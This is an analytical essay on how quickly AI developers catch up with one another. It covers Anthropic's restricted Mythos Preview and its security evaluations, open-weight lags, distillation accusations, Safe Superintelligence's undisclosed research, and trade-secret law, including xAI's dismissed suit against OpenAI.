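On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but let only selected organisations use it. Most rivals could neither see how Anthropic had built the model nor train their own models on its outputs. The case therefore helps to distinguish copying from other ways of catching up.

### Who could use the model

Anthropic withheld the model because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, which helps attackers as well as defenders. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, its staff had been able to use an early version since 24 February. Outside the company, Anthropic offered access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work.

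Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven such partners and mentions more than 40 other organisations. A few of the partners, including Google and Microsoft, build AI models, so the restriction did not exclude every rival. But the named partners did not include OpenAI or any Chinese developer.

Willison quotes Anthropic's warning that, at the current rate of progress, such capabilities would soon spread. The company thought another developer would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

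### Three successes in ten attempts

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on a simulated corporate network. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is easier to attack than a well-protected real one.

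Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the task in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10, the same as the first result for Mythos Preview. Counting from the day Anthropic's staff got their early version, OpenAI was at most 65 days behind. By either count, Anthropic's estimate of at least six months was far too long.

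Ten attempts are too few to show that two models are equally good. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded six times in ten. Even a difference of three successes could be luck, because two models with the same 45 per cent chance of success would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

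Other tests gave mixed results. GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter security exercises, according to Axios. Mythos Preview did slightly better on AISI's six longest exercises, and its newer version was the first model to complete a second simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic may still have been ahead in May, but OpenAI had roughly matched the version Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

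### Why OpenAI probably did not copy it

OpenAI had too little time to copy Mythos Preview. AISI had finished testing GPT-5.5 by 30 April, so if a training run takes three months, as Epoch AI assumes, GPT-5.5 must have started training in January or earlier. Anthropic's own staff did not get Mythos Preview until late February, so GPT-5.5 was probably well under way before OpenAI knew what Mythos Preview could do. OpenAI could have added some late training in response to the announcement, but it had no obvious way to obtain Mythos Preview's outputs to train on.

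An idea could still have passed between the companies earlier, since researchers change employers and talk to one another. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. But that would differ from the copying that followed o1, when rivals had seen a public demonstration and knew what to aim for.

The two companies may have taken the same route, even though they developed their models in parallel. Anthropic says the model is strong in security because it is good at understanding and modifying software in general. Every leading developer was trying to make its models better at programming, so any of them might have produced the same skill without aiming for it. If the companies also had similar amounts of compute, which Mertens and colleagues found to be the main driver of performance at the frontier, they could have reached this level at about the same time without either having a secret worth stealing.

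Steady progress across the industry would also make rivals look nearly equal. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of security tasks that leading models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a developer 23 days behind the leader could handle tasks about 11 per cent shorter, and one 65 days behind could handle tasks about 27 per cent shorter. A test with ten attempts would rarely detect such differences.

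Both models did much better than the trend predicted, though, so ordinary progress doesn't fully explain their results. AISI couldn't tell whether the results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. When two companies make such a jump at the same time, they probably have something in common, such as larger training runs or a method that both had found. Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos Preview is too general to show which. The case is good evidence that the lead was short, but it doesn't help much in working out how many routes there are.

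### How long leads last in general

Other leads have also been short. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026. A model typically led for about seven weeks, and o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

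The seven-week figure measures how long a model leads, which can differ from how long a company leads. If the leading company releases a better model, its old model's lead ends but the company's continues. The figure also doesn't reflect how far ahead the leader was, so a rival that passes it by a fraction of a point counts as much as one that passes it by a wide margin.

Open-weight models give another measure, because anyone can test them. They trail the best closed models by the following amounts.

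| What is compared | Source | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, GPT-4 to the first open-weight match, 2023–24 | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | More than a year |
| General ability, earlier average | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Security, most of 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Security, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
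| Security, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Judging furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

The average of four months may make the open models look closer than they are. Over the same period they were 8 points behind on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases its figure of four to seven months on the time between the releases of models that did about equally well. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short security exercises. On simulated networks it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, but AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has few of them. The later figure of six to seven months, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight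 models*, is for GLM-5.3 and comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened.

AISI also notes that the open models had caught up only with closed models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so its finding does not show how long open models will take to match the jump those two made.

### Did the developers drift apart?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "far more divergence" within a couple of years in Situational Awareness. He expected wider gaps between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models.

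Judging by released models, he was wrong about laboratories. They have mostly kept their methods secret, but the lead has still changed every few weeks, and OpenAI roughly matched a model that Anthropic had let very few people use. He was also wrong about open models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released a month after his essay, came more than a year after GPT-4. Open-weight models have since trailed the frontier by several months, with larger gaps on some skills than others.

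The gap between countries is harder to measure. In April 2026 the American government's testing centre estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models at designing web pages in a public comparison. Kimi K3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's leading model until June, in the wider comparison of text answers, and cost 40 per cent less. Aschenbrenner had expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default.

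Some Chinese developers see the gap differently. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, as saying that "the gap is actually widening". It also found that the difference in training compute between the best American and Chinese models had grown, though not dramatically. Chinese companies may therefore have to make up for a growing shortage of chips just to avoid falling further behind.

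A defender of Aschenbrenner can also point out that he predicted the leading laboratories would be far ahead unless they leaked their secrets. If Chinese companies caught up by using leaked methods, the narrow gap is the outcome he feared. But DeepSeek apparently worked out much of the method for R1 by itself, and GPT-5.5 can be explained without a leak from Anthropic.

Developers may also have better models than the ones they have released. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before telling the public, and by May it had a newer version that did better on AISI's tests. If a company kept its best model entirely to itself, that model would not appear in these measurements. The gaps between unreleased models could be larger than those between public models, or smaller if every company is holding back a similar model. Outsiders can't measure those gaps, so the forecast has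 failed only for the models they have been able to test.

### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Epoch AI published its essay on how poorer developers keep up with richer ones. A poorer developer may have a tenth of a leading developer's compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI asks whether inventing new methods, rebuilding a rival's methods or distilling a rival's models helps the poorer developer more than the richer one, because an improvement that both can use leaves the gap unchanged.

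Inventing better methods probably doesn't close the gap. A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to look for savings. They can also take more risks, because a failed training run costs them less than it would a company training a model many times larger. But richer companies can run more experiments and pay for better staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

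DeepSeek can learn by rebuilding OpenAI's methods, but OpenAI can learn even more easily from DeepSeek, which publishes its methods. Researchers also move between rivals in both directions. Epoch AI cites an economic study which found that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent. The study didn't measure compute, but Epoch AI doubts that benefits of this size could make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

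Distillation is the most promising of the three because it mainly helps whoever is behind, but how much compute it saves is uncertain. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, this saved several-fold in pretraining compute on hard science questions and at least a hundredfold on a set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI is suspicious of such a large difference between tests. It looked for savings that hold across many tests and found, for example, that the open model Olmo 3 needed a sixth as many tokens as comparable models. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

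Distillation cannot transfer all of a large model's knowledge to a very small one. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on the science questions, compared with 62.1 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it and 33.8 per cent for one with 1.5 billion parameters. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse on everything else, especially recalling facts.

Epoch AI's rough conclusion is that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. This fits the observed lags surprisingly well. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, and developers also use 4.1 times as much compute each year, as Gundlach and colleagues reported. Effective compute at the frontier then grows about 12-fold a year, so a developer with a tenth of the compute is about 11 months behind. If distillation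 narrows the gap by a factor of three to five, the delay falls to between three and six months. The observed lag for open-weight models is four months on average. The agreement could be a coincidence, since every number in the calculation is uncertain and the followers also benefit from published methods.

### The accusations of distillation

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of large-scale training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. At about 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into smaller models. Nathan Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

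Anthropic competes with these companies, and the accusation does not show how much of their progress came from Claude. Independent checks are weak. Some analysts compare the words that different models overuse, and their results suggest that DeepSeek stopped learning from OpenAI's models and started learning from Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much to trust this method, and it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

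Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5, a public Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Anthropic blocks Claude's answers to advanced requests about attacking software. A model trained mainly on Claude's outputs would therefore be strong in general but weak at security.

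Kimi K3 fits that description. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32 per cent on a set of 41 security problems, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder. On the 32-step network, it succeeded once in 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps, one more than Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older. The two best public models succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

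The pattern is suggestive, but Moonshot could also have chosen to spend less on security, or lacked the compute to train for it. GLM-5.2 did even worse than Kimi K3 on both tests. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, at most about six weeks before Kimi K3. That left Moonshot enough time to collect examples for late training, but too little for Fable 5 to have influenced a pretraining run of several months. If Claude's outputs were important, most of them probably came from earlier models.

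If The Decoder's explanation is right, withholding a model would have slowed Moonshot, which depended partly on Claude's answers, but not OpenAI, which could develop the same skill itself. Epoch AI had noted, as one limit of distillation, that leading developers could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. A developer that does so gives up the income from everyone else.

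### What a short lead is worth if AI does the research

A short lead is worth more if progress speeds up, as Bostrom argued. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies the future of AI, made a similar argument for slower progress than Bostrom had in mind in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He was replying to people who cited Paul Christiano's objection that one project can't out-innovate everyone else combined. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's guess that AI would make the future resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project could dominate at 30 per cent or more.

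He started with history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others. But if progress were 10 times faster, a 3-year lead would bring the same advantage, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months would.

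He then explained how a project could build up such a lead without outpacing the rest of the world. Each project can use its own unpublished innovations and everything that others publish. Suppose the leader makes 12 innovations a year and the runner-up 10, and both keep them secret, while thirty smaller developers make 5 each and publish them all. After two years the leader has 24 secret innovations and the runner-up has 20, and both can use the 300 public ones. The smaller developers have together produced far more than the leader, but the leader is still ahead, and its advantage over the runner-up grows every year. That advantage would grow faster if having more innovations helped a project make new ones.

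Leaks, spies and sales would reduce the advantage. Kokotajlo argued that these would not speed up 10 to 100 times along with research, because people and institutions would still be much the same. He also thought the leader could fund itself with investors' money for years without selling anything that rivals could copy. He thought an alliance of the other projects would be hard to organise, because progress in AI depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He presented this as an argument from analogy and was not very confident in it.

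Recent leads are at the low end of what he needs. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a seven-week lead would be like 1.3 to 13 years of progress in that period, and a four-month lead would be like 3 to 33 years. Only the four-month lead would reach 30 years, and only at close to the highest speed.

His model also leaves out independent discovery. If rivals take two months on average to discover each of the leader's secrets themselves, a leader that makes 12 innovations a year will hold about two secrets at any time, however long it continues. If research becomes ten times faster but rivals still take two months, the leader will hold about 20. But if AI also makes rivals ten times faster at rediscovery, the number falls back to about two, and each secret lasts six days on average.

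The value of a short lead therefore depends partly on how rivals catch up. Leaks and stolen files would still arrive at roughly human speed, as Kokotajlo assumed, and the leader would make more progress during each week of delay. But rivals that do their own research would speed up too, and the near-tie between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looks more like the result of independent research. Building data centres and training models would also take time, however good the AI researchers were.

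AI had also not transformed the pace of research by April 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors more than the previous trend would have suggested, but attributed the gains to factors other than research done by AI. It concluded that the model could not compress two years of progress into one, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

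In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. Even if Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. This calculation may understate the effect, because Claude can also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

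Compute could matter even more once AI does most of the research. Epoch AI points out that leading companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research than competitors can, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stays the same. A competitor with a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many copies of an equally good AI researcher.

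## Safe Superintelligence, and what protects an undisclosed method

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has disclosed far less about its work than Anthropic did about Mythos Preview. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It has never released a model or explained its method, yet investors have given it billions of dollars. This makes it the clearest example of a well-known company claiming to have a secret recipe.

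### Billions of dollars and no product

The founders promised to release a single product, a safe superintelligence, and nothing before it. Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. SSI then had about 20 employees and discouraged them from mentioning the company on their LinkedIn profiles. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a cage that blocks radio signals before entering the office.

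The table shows the funding rounds listed in FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by a forecasting company.

| Date | Amount raised | Value investors put on SSI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | About $5 billion from Nvidia | Not disclosed |

Bloomberg reported the last amount, and Nvidia has not confirmed it, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026). Nvidia (2026) and SSI said in their joint announcement that the deal would increase SSI's compute about tenfold, and that Nvidia had invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's research. They called that research a new direction but did not describe it.

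In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said that the company would soon launch its first model. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress, and that a Toronto researcher claimed to have used a remarkable model from an unnamed company. According to the article, experts thought SSI had found a way for a model to update its parameters while reading a document, so that it would keep what it learned. By that autumn SSI had about 50 employees and had still published no model, paper or demonstration. FutureSearch estimated a 5 per cent chance that it would release or announce anything before the end of the year.

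### What Sutskever thinks is missing

Sutskever explained his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said today's models generalise far worse than people do, meaning they are bad at applying what they have learned to new situations. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A student who did very well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. Poor generalisation could explain why a model can pass a very hard test but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first.

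People also learn from much less data. Evolution may have given us a head start in seeing and walking, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But people learn algebra and programming well too, and our ancestors needed neither. Sutskever concluded that people have a better general way of learning and that a machine could have one as well. He said he had many opinions about how it works, but that this was one of the ideas researchers no longer discuss freely. He acknowledged that neurons might do more computation than we think, which would make the goal harder to reach.

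Such a method would be the refrigerator in the earlier comparison, rather than a better-lined icebox, at least if ordinary training could never make up for poor generalisation. Sutskever imagined that SSI's system would start out like a brilliant 15-year-old, without knowing everything but able to learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. He thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

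### Why a small company might find it first

Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because they could be confident that more data and compute would produce a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. As a result they all started doing the same thing, and there are now more companies than ideas. He expected their approach to keep improving for some time and then "peter out".

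If he is right, there are far fewer independent searches than AI companies. Twenty companies refining the same approach will not find a method outside it, so a small company that looks elsewhere may have few competitors. But he gave little evidence that the usual approach would stop working. Five months after the interview, Mythos Preview did better than earlier trends predicted. This counts somewhat against him, though he had not said when the slowdown would come.

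He also argued that a breakthrough needs little compute to demonstrate. Researchers trained AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, on two graphics chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he thought equivalent to about two of today's. In the 1990s, by contrast, people had good ideas but could test them only at a scale too small to convince anyone.

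Patel objected that researchers adopted the transformer only after it had succeeded at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer without the compute that larger companies have. He added that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total.

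Sutskever replied that the gap in research compute is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. Larger companies use much of their compute to serve customers, and they need engineers and salespeople for their products. They also divide their research among many projects, while SSI can concentrate. He thought SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others that its approach was correct, though he agreed that more would help to build the best possible system.

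That reply is persuasive for some kinds of idea but not others. Suppose testing each of the 50 ideas takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount Barnett's trend implies for a typical improvement in 2028. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed, each test would cost about $1.4 million and all 50 about $70 million, which SSI could easily afford. But if an idea's value becomes clear only at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4o's training compute, testing all 50 would cost about $2.6 billion, nearly everything SSI had raised by the time of the interview. Gundlach and colleagues' warning about methods that look unimpressive in small experiments is therefore especially relevant to a company like SSI.

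### Why it might not stay ahead

Sutskever was much less optimistic about keeping a discovery exclusive. When Patel suggested that releasing a system that learns like a person would show others how to build one, Sutskever replied that it would show them only that "something different is possible", and that they would then try to work out the method. This existence-proof effect seems to have helped DeepSeek after o1. Sutskever thought companies' technical approaches would probably converge eventually, though he was more confident that they would come to agree on how to make such systems safe. He thought the most likely outcome was several very powerful AIs appearing at roughly the same time.

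In the simple model, an existence proof could greatly shorten a lead. Suppose only two companies are searching outside the usual approach, each tests four ideas a year, and one idea in two hundred works. If nothing changed after the first success, the lead would average 50 years. But a success would attract others. If eight more companies joined the search, and the product's behaviour let all nine followers rule out nine-tenths of the ideas without discarding any that work, the lead would average less than seven months, even if no company copied anything.

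Sutskever said that when everyone works within the same paradigm, compute becomes one of the big differences between companies. This is a further problem for SSI, because if its method works and rivals adopt it, they will all be in the same paradigm again, and the companies with the most chips will have the advantage. Sutskever's earlier successes did not give their owners lasting leads either. He worked on AlexNet, the GPT models and the research that led to o1, and rivals soon built similar systems each time, though they had published descriptions of AlexNet and the early GPT models to follow.

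Patel thought that a company with a human-like learner might still pull away from its rivals. It could put copies of the system into every kind of job and combine what they learned, which human workers can't do. Its lead would then come from accumulated experience, which a rival that discovered the method six months later would still lack. Sutskever expected companies to specialise instead. One might spend a lot of compute on becoming excellent at litigation, and competitors would choose other fields rather than repeat its training. Patel pointed out that this works only if several companies get the learner at about the same time. Sutskever called that a valid argument but had a strong intuition that events would not go that way. Patel's objection is more convincing, because the leader could enter many fields before anyone else had a learner at all.

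SSI originally planned to go straight to superintelligence without selling anything first. That would delay the existence proof and give rivals no outputs to train on, much as Kokotajlo imagined for a leading project. But Sutskever told Patel that he had come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually, because people struggle to imagine powerful AI until they see it. Releasing it gradually would remove some of the protection for his method.

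Investors could still make money from SSI even if its lead is short. At a price of $32 billion, an investor who gives SSI a 5 per cent chance of success needs it to be worth about $640 billion if it succeeds, and more to make up for the years of waiting. Investors already value OpenAI and Anthropic at around a trillion dollars each, though neither has kept rivals away for long, so SSI may only need to become one of several leading companies. A government that hoped the method would give its country a long lead in advanced AI would have more reason to be disappointed.

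### What outsiders can judge

Gross, SSI's chief executive, left in June 2025 and joined Meta. Patel asked Sutskever why a founder would leave if SSI was making breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that Meta had offered to buy the company while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. He refused, but Gross in some sense accepted and got the chance to cash out his stake soon. Nobody else from SSI had joined Meta.

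His answer makes the departure less alarming, since many people would take a large, certain payment over a larger, uncertain one. Gross may also have known less about the method than Sutskever. When Gross left, Sutskever wrote in SSI's *Updates* (2025) that the technical team "continues to report to me". Still, the departure is mild evidence against a breakthrough in 2025, because a founder who had seen one would have a strong reason to stay.

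The Nvidia deal is better evidence for SSI, because Nvidia's staff saw some of the research before investing and can presumably tell a serious research programme from an empty one. But Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will use, and Globes thought Nvidia would probably recover its investment through those sales. Nvidia could therefore profit even if SSI's method fails. For this reason, FutureSearch treats the deal as an endorsement by a business partner, not an independent assessment.

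The investors also make the secret harder to keep. Alphabet, which owns Google and competes with SSI, has invested in SSI and sells it access to Google's AI chips, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025). Nothing suggests that Alphabet has seen the method. But Nvidia has seen part of the research, and its customers include most of SSI's rivals.

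Sutskever told Patel that SSI had some promising ideas about generalisation, wanted to find out whether they were correct, and had made good progress in the past year. By July 2026 he was more confident, and said in the announcement with Nvidia that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". He does not claim that the method works, and he gave outsiders no result to support either statement. They can judge his record and his investors' confidence, but they cannot tell from these whether it does.

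### Two companies that reveal more

Yann LeCun also thinks language models are the wrong route, and he founded Advanced Machine Intelligence to develop an alternative, but his approach is public. He described it, under the name JEPA, in a 2022 paper while he worked at Meta. Meta later released V-JEPA 2, so critics can test what it can and can't do. If LeCun's company succeeds, rivals will know where to start, so its lead will have to come from unpublished improvements, data or speed. SSI hasn't disclosed its method, so critics can't assess it and rivals would have to guess which direction to take.

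Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded, puts much more emphasis on compute than SSI does. It has agreed to use at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems, starting in early 2027, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026). Only the largest AI companies have approached that amount. By comparison, FutureSearch's central forecast for SSI in 2028 is 0.29 gigawatts. Thinking Machines says users will be able to adapt its products to their own needs, but this reveals little about how the company trains its models. Nvidia has invested in both companies, so it is backing more than one route.

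### What trade-secret law covers

Under the main federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue anyone who obtains its secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidentiality. It can also sue anyone who uses or reveals the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody obtained it that way. The company must have made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and SSI's precautions with phones and LinkedIn profiles would help it show that it did. A court can award damages and order the defendant to stop using the secret.

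The act expressly permits independent derivation and reverse engineering (working out a method by studying a product). A company that independently developed SSI's exact method could use it, sell it or publish it. SSI would have no claim, even if it could prove that it had the idea years earlier. A company that reached the same capability by another route would be even safer. The law therefore does not protect SSI against the convergence that Sutskever expects.

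A patent would protect an inventor against independent discovery for up to 20 years, but the inventor must publish the method to get one. American courts have made it difficult to patent mathematical ideas, and a patent is hard to enforce when its holder can't see how a rival trains its models. Google has a patent on the transformer, yet its competitors built their products on the design. Contracts can also help, and OpenAI uses its terms of service to restrict distillation, but a contract binds only the people who accept it.

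Departing employees are a more immediate problem for SSI than reverse engineering, since it has no product to study. California, where SSI has one of its two offices, refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that bar former employees from working for a competitor. Federal law also prevents a judge from blocking a new job merely because of what the person knows. The quantitative trading firms that Aschenbrenner offered as a model often pay former employees to stay away from competitors for a year or more, but a California court would not enforce those agreements. If SSI keeps a staff of 50 and one in ten leaves each year, then after five years, the low end of Sutskever's forecast, 25 people who know something about its research will be working elsewhere.

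The law also protects SSI's knowledge of what fails, but in practice that is the hardest kind of secret to defend. A new employer that uses a successful method described by a former SSI employee may leave traces of it in its code or training records. If the former employee only advises colleagues against an experiment, however, the experiment never takes place, and SSI would have great difficulty proving why.

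### What xAI had to show

A recent lawsuit shows how difficult it is to build a legal case from a suspicion of trade secret theft. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in federal court in California under the Defend Trade Secrets Act and the state's unfair competition law. The complaint concerned eight employees who had left for OpenAI, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses xAI's Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI said that former employees had taken source code for its chatbot, Grok, and other confidential information.

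Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but let xAI revise it. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation by the defendant. Lin found that xAI had described what its former employees did but almost nothing that OpenAI did. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) quotes her as saying that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI had induced the employees to steal secrets, or that the employees had used any stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI.

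xAI had asked the court to infer from the employees' moves, and from their similar jobs at OpenAI, that OpenAI must have benefited. According to the legal site Mondaq, federal courts in that part of the country consistently refuse to draw this inference. They demand specific facts about how the defendant used the secret, and a California court had ruled in 2010 that merely possessing a secret is not enough. This puts a plaintiff in a difficult position. Evidence of use is normally inside the rival company, and the plaintiff can't usually compel the rival to hand over documents until the case has survived this stage. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate. Lin refused, saying it should have investigated sufficiently before it sued, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

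The revised complaint focused on one engineer, Xuechen Li. xAI alleged that he gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him and discussed information connected with Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025. xAI said OpenAI had a motive because it was behind in reinforcement learning and other late-stage training, areas Li knew from his work at xAI, and because its next update could not compete on complex reasoning. OpenAI said that Li never worked for it and that it never obtained any of xAI's secrets, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*.

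Lin dismissed this version on 15 June. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, that his presentation contained any, or that OpenAI's engineers knew it might. She wrote that asking candidates about their past work is a normal part of hiring, and that treating it as an attempt to obtain secrets could make employers liable whenever they asked. She dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claims again, and said it would be "futile" to continue, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. Only a successful appeal could revive the suit. The decision does not rule out that someone took something from xAI, because the case ended before the court weighed evidence.

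Such cases are harder still when independent discovery is likely, because a rival's success is then weak evidence of theft. Suppose an observer sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival stole a method, and the rival matches the developer within six months. Assume that a thief would manage this 90 per cent of the time. The observer's suspicion should rise only to 27 per cent if honest rivals would manage it 60 per cent of the time, but to 82 per cent if they would manage it 5 per cent of the time. Several companies matched o1 within about six months, apparently by their own work, so a similar result in reinforcement learning is weak evidence of wrongdoing. If SSI's method is as unusual as Sutskever believes, a rival's success would be stronger evidence. SSI would still need specific facts about what the rival did, and to pursue the case it would have to explain its method to the court and the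 rival's lawyers, even if the judge sealed the documents.
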